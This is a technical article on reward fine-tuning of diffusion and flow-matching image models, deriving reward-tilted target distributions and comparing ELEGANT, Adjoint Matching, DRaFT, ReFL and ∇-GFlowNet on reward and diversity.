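One could compare a fine-tuned model with the tilt by weighting each of the base model's images by exp(r(x)/β) before computing their mean, covariance or coverage. Jena and colleagues' 50 images per prompt would be enough only for a mild tilt. If rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, weighting multiplies the effective sample size by about exp(−σ²/β²). At β = σ, 50 weighted images are equivalent to about 18 unweighted ones. At β = σ/2, they are equivalent to about one, and matching the precision of 50 unweighted images would take roughly 2,700 per prompt.

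## What changes when the training loss names a reference distribution

A KL penalty on finished images would give the tilted distribution, but a training program usually can't compute it, because a diffusion model doesn't provide the probability of the images it makes. The program can instead compare the fine-tuned model with the base model at each sampling step and use the sum of those comparisons as the penalty. The optimum is then the tilted distribution only under conditions that DRaFT with a simple KL term doesn't meet.

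### A cost on every change to the sampler

Uehara and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a control problem. With a sampler that adds fresh noise, one small step of the base model is

dx = f(x, t) dτ + σ(t) dw

where f is the direction in which the base model moves the image, dτ is the length of the step and dw is the fresh noise. Fine-tuning adds a push u(x, t) to f, and it may also change the distribution of the starting noise from ν_base to ν. Their method, ELEGANT, maximises

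E[r(x_0)] − β · E[ ½ ∫ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² / σ(t)² dτ + log( ν(x_T) / ν_base(x_T) ) ]

(The printed objective also halves the log term, but the paper's own formula for the best ν needs it at full weight.)

The second expectation is the KL divergence between the two models' whole paths from x_T to x_0. It splits into two parts:

KL(paths) = KL(p, p_base) + E[ KL(paths that end at x_0) ]

The first part is the penalty in J. The second part is zero if the fine-tuned model reaches each finished image by the same routes as the base model, in the same proportions. The best solution therefore keeps the base model's routes and maximises J, which gives the tilted distribution.

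Reaching this optimum generally requires new starting noise as well. Define

V(x_T) = −log E_base[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_T ]

which is low when the base model tends to produce good images from x_T. The best ν is proportional to ν_base(x_T) · exp(−V(x_T)), so promising noises become more common. To approximate it, ELEGANT first generates images with the base model and fits a network that predicts the reward from the starting noise. It then trains a second diffusion process to generate the noise, and only after that does it fine-tune the image generator.

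The penalty worked fairly well on the DNA task. At β = 0.01, ELEGANT reached a learned score of 0.989 and a true score of 0.88, compared with 0.76 without a penalty. Uehara and colleagues also tried two substitutes for a penalty, but neither reduced over-optimisation much. Training only the last fifth of the sampling run, as in DRaFT-K, gave a true score of 0.78, and AlignProp's random cut-off gave 0.77.

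ELEGANT still lost much of the base model's variety. At β = 0.005, the average edit distance between two of its sequences was 2.5, less than half the base model's.

The same run had a path divergence of 82, which looks too high for the exact optimum. At that optimum, the path divergence equals the divergence between finished sequences, which can't exceed log 65,536, or about 11, if the base model produces all 65,536 sequences about equally often. Much of the 82 may therefore come from reaching sequences by paths that the base model rarely takes. Some may also come from the continuous values that the diffusion model works with before turning them into letters.

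### Information left in the starting noise

Most fine-tuning methods do not change the starting noise. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a path-wise KL penalty then has a biased optimum.

If the distribution of x_T can't change, each starting noise is a separate optimisation problem. For a given x_T, the best distribution of images is the base model's distribution from that noise, tilted by the reward:

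p(x_0 | x_T) = p_base(x_0 | x_T) · exp( r(x_0)/β + V(x_T) )

The factor exp(V(x_T)) makes the probabilities for that noise add up to 1. In the ordinary tilt, a single constant Z does this for all images together. Here each noise has its own constant, and averaging over the noises gives

p(x_0) = p_base(x_0) · exp(r(x_0)/β) · E_base[ exp(V(x_T)) | x_0 ]

The last factor is the bias. If an image contains no information about the noise it came from, the factor is the same for every image and the result is the reward-tilted distribution. Otherwise, the factor is smallest for images that come from noises that tend to produce high-reward images, so it counteracts the reward.

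The two-peak example shows the size of the effect. At β = 1, the tilt puts 73% of the outputs near the better peak, +1. Suppose half of the noises lead to +1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Tilting each group separately puts 96% of the first group's outputs and 23% of the second's near +1, for an average of 60%. If the noise fully determines the peak, the share stays at 50%.

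DDIM is this last case because each x_T leads to exactly one image. There is nothing to reweight, so V(x_T) equals −r(x_0)/β, which cancels the reward. Any change to the image makes the KL divergence infinite. With the exact path-wise penalty and fixed starting noise, the optimum is therefore the base model for every β above zero.

The DDIM sampler G can produce exactly the tilted distribution without being changed, provided its starting noise x_T has density proportional to ν_base(x_T) · exp(r(G(x_T))/β). That noise distribution can be hard to sample from, because it can be as complicated as the distribution of images.

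### What a squared difference penalises

Clark and colleagues' KL term is a squared difference in noise predictions. It can't be the exact path-wise divergence under DDIM, because that divergence becomes infinite when fine-tuning changes an image, while their term stays finite. The optimum of the loss with this term must therefore differ from the base model, but it isn't the reward-tilted distribution either.

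For example, with a one-step sampler, the image is a linear function of the noise prediction, so the squared difference is proportional to the squared distance between the images that the two models make from the same noise. This is the transport cost from the comparison with early stopping. In the Gaussian example, the optimum under this cost has the tilt's mean but a smaller variance.

*Reward Score Matching* lists DRaFT, ReFL and Adjoint Matching as special cases of one loss. In all of them the network learns to match a target made of the base model's score (the gradient of the log-density at a given noise level) plus a correction from the reward. This seems to give DRaFT a reference after all. But multiplying out the paper's coefficients for DRaFT gives a reward term that doesn't depend on β, plus

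β · ‖ε_θ − ε_base‖²

at each step. Setting β = 0 removes the base model and leaves the reward-only gradient of 2023. The common formula therefore covers DRaFT with an optional penalty.

This penalty also weights the steps differently from the path-wise divergence. When a sampler adds noise of variance σ_t², the KL divergence between one step of each model is the squared difference of the step means, divided by 2σ_t². In terms of noise predictions, the correct weight varies from step to step, but the penalty above uses β at every step. A squared penalty on DRaFT would need the correct weight at each step, and the sampler would need to add enough fresh noise to erase the information in x_T.

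### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by choosing the sampler's noise so that x_0 and x_T are independent under the base model. They call such a schedule memoryless. For a flow matching model that blends image and noise as (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, it is

σ(t)² = 2t / (1 − t)

The memoryless noise schedule is infinite at t = 1, where the sample is pure noise, and falls to zero at the finished image. It adds so much noise early in sampling that the finished image doesn't depend on the starting sample. A matching change in the drift preserves the distribution at every noise level, so the base model still generates the same distribution of images. For diffusion models, this schedule is the continuous-time version of DDPM.

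The noise is necessary only during fine-tuning. Once training reaches its optimum, a noise-free sampler also produces the tilted distribution. Some schedules with more noise also make x_0 and x_T independent, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this schedule allows switching to any other sampler afterwards.

Their training method, also called Adjoint Matching, turns the control problem into a regression:

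1. Generate images with the current model and the memoryless noise.
2. Compute the gradient of r/β at each finished image and carry it back through the base model's steps, which gives a vector a_t for each step.
3. Train the push u to match σ(t)² · a_t, by minimising the sum of ‖u/σ(t) − σ(t) · a_t‖² over the steps.

The reward gradient here sets how far the fine-tuned model should be from the base model, unlike in DRaFT.

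DRaFT's gradient is zero at the collapsed generator, whereas Adjoint Matching moves the generator back towards the base model. The zero reward gradient there makes every a_t zero, so the regression target is u = 0, which is the base model. More generally, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the expected loss has only one critical point, the optimal control. The proof lets u be any function, so it doesn't rule out other critical points for a network with a limited number of weights.

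The experiments also depart from the theory. The researchers added small offsets to σ(t), partly to avoid dividing by zero and partly because a little extra noise near the end made training much faster. They also capped the loss at each step. About three quarters of the terms from the first ten steps exceeded the cap and contributed no gradient, while nearly all terms from the last ten steps did contribute. In practice, Adjoint Matching therefore learns much more from the late steps, a little like truncated backpropagation.

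### Adjoint Matching against DRaFT and ReFL

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned their own text-to-image flow matching model with ImageReward, using 40 sampling steps. They multiplied the reward by λ, so β = 1/λ. They also measured HPSv2 and per-prompt DreamSim diversity, which they did not use in training.

In each cell below, the first number comes from sampling with the memoryless noise and the second from sampling without noise. ReFL and DRaFT used the same kind of sampler for training and for generating test images, while the control methods always used noise in training. "Exact penalty" means backpropagating through the whole sampler with the path-wise penalty in the loss, which is essentially full DRaFT with the correct KL term.

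| Method | Updates | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | −1.38 / −0.92 | 16.19 / 17.89 | 53.6 / 56.5 |
| ReFL | 6,000 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 22.24 / 23.06 | 32.7 / 32.7 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | 1,500 | −0.56 / 0.42 | 19.98 / 24.06 | 42.0 / 36.5 |
| DRaFT-1, short run | 1,000 | 0.91 / 0.63 | 23.63 / 21.92 | 35.2 / 38.5 |
| DRaFT-1, long run | 4,000 | 1.36 / 1.25 | 24.61 / 24.37 | 25.5 / 27.4 |
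| Exact penalty, λ = 12,500 | 1,000 | −0.56 / −0.55 | 20.04 / 19.73 | 54.9 / 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 24.12 / 23.29 | 40.9 / 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 1,000 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 24.95 / 24.49 | 34.5 / 37.2 |

The long DRaFT-1 run scored highest, by a wide margin, on the reward it trained on. Adjoint Matching at λ = 12,500 matched or slightly exceeded DRaFT-1's HPSv2 score and kept far more variety. The DRaFT-1 run took about 39 hours and the Adjoint Matching run about 43. With moderate guidance, the difference in variety at similar HPSv2 scores was about as large.

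When sampled with noise, the short DRaFT-1 run had about the same ImageReward score as Adjoint Matching at λ = 12,500 (0.91 vs. 0.88) and about the same diversity (35.2 vs. 34.5). Early stopping achieved this in roughly 10 hours, a quarter of the training time. However, DRaFT-1 had a lower HPSv2 score (23.63 vs. 24.95), so the benefit of the reference in this comparison is that more of the reward gain carries over to another preference model.

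The objective with the exact penalty also has the tilted distribution as its optimum, but training with it hardly improved the reward. Training was unstable at the usual learning rate, so the researchers halved it. The instability is consistent with the problems that long chains of Jacobians cause for full DRaFT, and it shows that including the right reference distribution in the loss helps little if the model can't reach the optimum by following the gradient.

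Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also tested Adjoint Matching at λ = 12,500 with constant noise, σ = 1, in place of the memoryless schedule. ImageReward reached only 0.01 instead of 0.88. They attribute this to bias from the starting noise, but that is probably only part of the reason. In the two-peak example with noise that is 90% informative, the share near +1 is already 99.98% at β = 0.1, so the bias has almost vanished, and these runs used a far smaller β. Slower learning with constant noise may explain much of the difference.

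Adjoint Matching probably stopped well short of the tilted distribution it targets. At λ = 12,500, raising the learning rate and slightly changing an optimiser setting increased ImageReward from 0.88 to 1.13 and lowered diversity from 34.5 to 26.7. The tilted distribution doesn't depend on either setting, so at least one of the two runs can't have reached it.

A rough calculation for λ = 1,000 also suggests that training stopped short of the optimum. Picking the best of a million base images gives a distribution whose divergence from the base model is at most 12.8, so its KL penalty at β = 0.001 is at most 0.013. If the ImageReward scores for a prompt were normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of a million would average about 2.4 above the base model's −0.92, or roughly 1.5. The tilt maximises J, so its average reward would have to be at least 1.5 − 0.013. The trained model reached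 0.45, so its variety is partly a result of unfinished training, as it is for a DRaFT model stopped early.

### Gradient-informed GFlowNets

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an output step by step and is trained to produce each output with probability proportional to a given weight. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the weight p_base(x) · exp(λ · r(x)), so the target is again the tilted distribution, with β = 1/λ.

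Their method, ∇-GFlowNet, starts from a balance condition. The probability that moves from a noisy state to a cleaner one must equal the probability that the noising process would move back:

p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) · F(x_t) = q(x_t | x_{t−1}) · F(x_{t−1})

Here q is the noising process and F(x_t) is the total weight that passes through x_t. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x_{t−1} brings in the gradient of the reward. The base model satisfies a similar equation with the same q, so subtracting one from the other removes q:

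∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) − ∇log p_base(x_{t−1} | x_t) = ∇log F̃(x_{t−1})

where F̃ is the ratio of the two models' F. The left side measures how far the fine-tuned step is from the base step, and the right side tells how far it should be. At the finished image the right side is λ · ∇r. At noisier states, ∇-GFlowNet uses the reward gradient at the one-step prediction plus a correction from a small second network.

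Liu, Xiao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 200 updates with each of three rewards and averaged three random seeds. They evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward for each method. "Two-sided" means that training also used the version of the equation that comes from differentiating with respect to x_t. Each cell gives the reward and then the DreamSim diversity:

| Method | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
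|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.83 / 35.9 | 0.238 / 37.8 | −0.04 / 41.1 |
| ReFL | 9.53 / 8.2 | 0.367 / 19.8 | 0.14 / 36.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 10.16 / 4.2 | 0.370 / 19.0 | 0.16 / 37.3 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.21 / 6.4 | 0.375 / 21.1 | 0.14 / 37.6 |
| ∇-GFlowNet, one-sided | 7.86 / 29.2 | 0.353 / 24.4 | 0.53 / 35.9 |
| ∇-GFlowNet, two-sided | 7.90 / 29.7 | 0.353 / 24.4 | 0.22 / 39.9 |

On the aesthetic score, DRaFT-1 gained about twice as much reward as ∇-GFlowNet but kept 12% of the base model's diversity, while ∇-GFlowNet kept 83%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward makes this gap as large as possible, because a collapsing model tends to reach its highest reward late in the collapse. But Liu, Xiao and colleagues also plotted a checkpoint every five updates, and ∇-GFlowNet still had the better trade-off between reward and diversity.

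The difference was smaller with HPSv2. ∇-GFlowNet achieved about 85% of DRaFT's gain and kept 65% of the diversity, while the two DRaFT versions kept 50% and 56%.

With ImageReward, DRaFT scored lower than ∇-GFlowNet even on the reward used for training. The loss for DRaFT and ReFL used ReLU(r), which may explain the low score. The base model's average score was slightly below zero, so many of the early images probably gave no gradient. The one-sided ∇-GFlowNet had the highest reward in this table but less diversity than either DRaFT version, so including a reference in the loss didn't guarantee more diversity than a reward-only run that had made little progress.

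It is also doubtful that ∇-GFlowNet reached its tilted distribution. *Reward Score Matching* found that the correction network has almost no effect in practice, which leaves the reward gradient biased at the noisy steps, where the one-step prediction is least like a finished image. Replacing this gradient with the one at the finished image and giving the noisy steps more weight made the reward rise faster, while the trade-off between reward and distance from the base model remained competitive. According to the paper, these changes don't eliminate reward hacking.

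### Weak penalties and narrow targets

Some related penalties, unlike the exact KL penalty, are finite at a point mass, so they can allow complete collapse when their weight is too low.

One such penalty adds noise to both models' images before comparing them. In the Gaussian example, let the fine-tuned model produce N(m, v), and add noise of variance τ² to both sides. The penalty is then β times

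KL( N(m, v + τ²), N(0, 1 + τ²) )

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v + τ² = β(1 + τ²) / (β + 1 + τ²)

With τ² = 0, the best variance is the tilt's variance, β/(1 + β). With τ² = 0.5 and β = 1, it is 0.1 instead of 0.5. When β is at or below τ²(1 + τ²), which is 0.75 here, the best variance is zero. The optimum is then a point mass, even though the loss includes a KL divergence from the base model, because the added noise supplies the spread that the generator would otherwise have to supply.

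Averaging the penalty over many noise levels avoids the threshold only if the levels near zero have enough weight. Anyone using such a penalty should therefore check whether it is finite for a model that always produces the same image, since a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

The exact tilt never becomes a point mass in this example, but it can come close. At β = 0.01 its standard deviation is about 0.1, compared with 1 for the base model. Published runs use smaller values of β. ∇-GFlowNet multiplied HPSv2 by 500,000, so in its target a score difference of 0.0001 between two images multiplies their relative odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Training such a method to convergence could remove much of the variety that its short runs preserve.

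Raising β broadens the target but lowers the reward, and in the sweep of KL weights on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it recovered little of the lost diversity. An objective with a diversity term, as in *Distribution-Based Regularization*, can instead favour a varied set of images even when one image scores highest. The optimum of such an objective generally isn't the tilted distribution, so distance from that distribution would no longer be the right test of whether training had worked.
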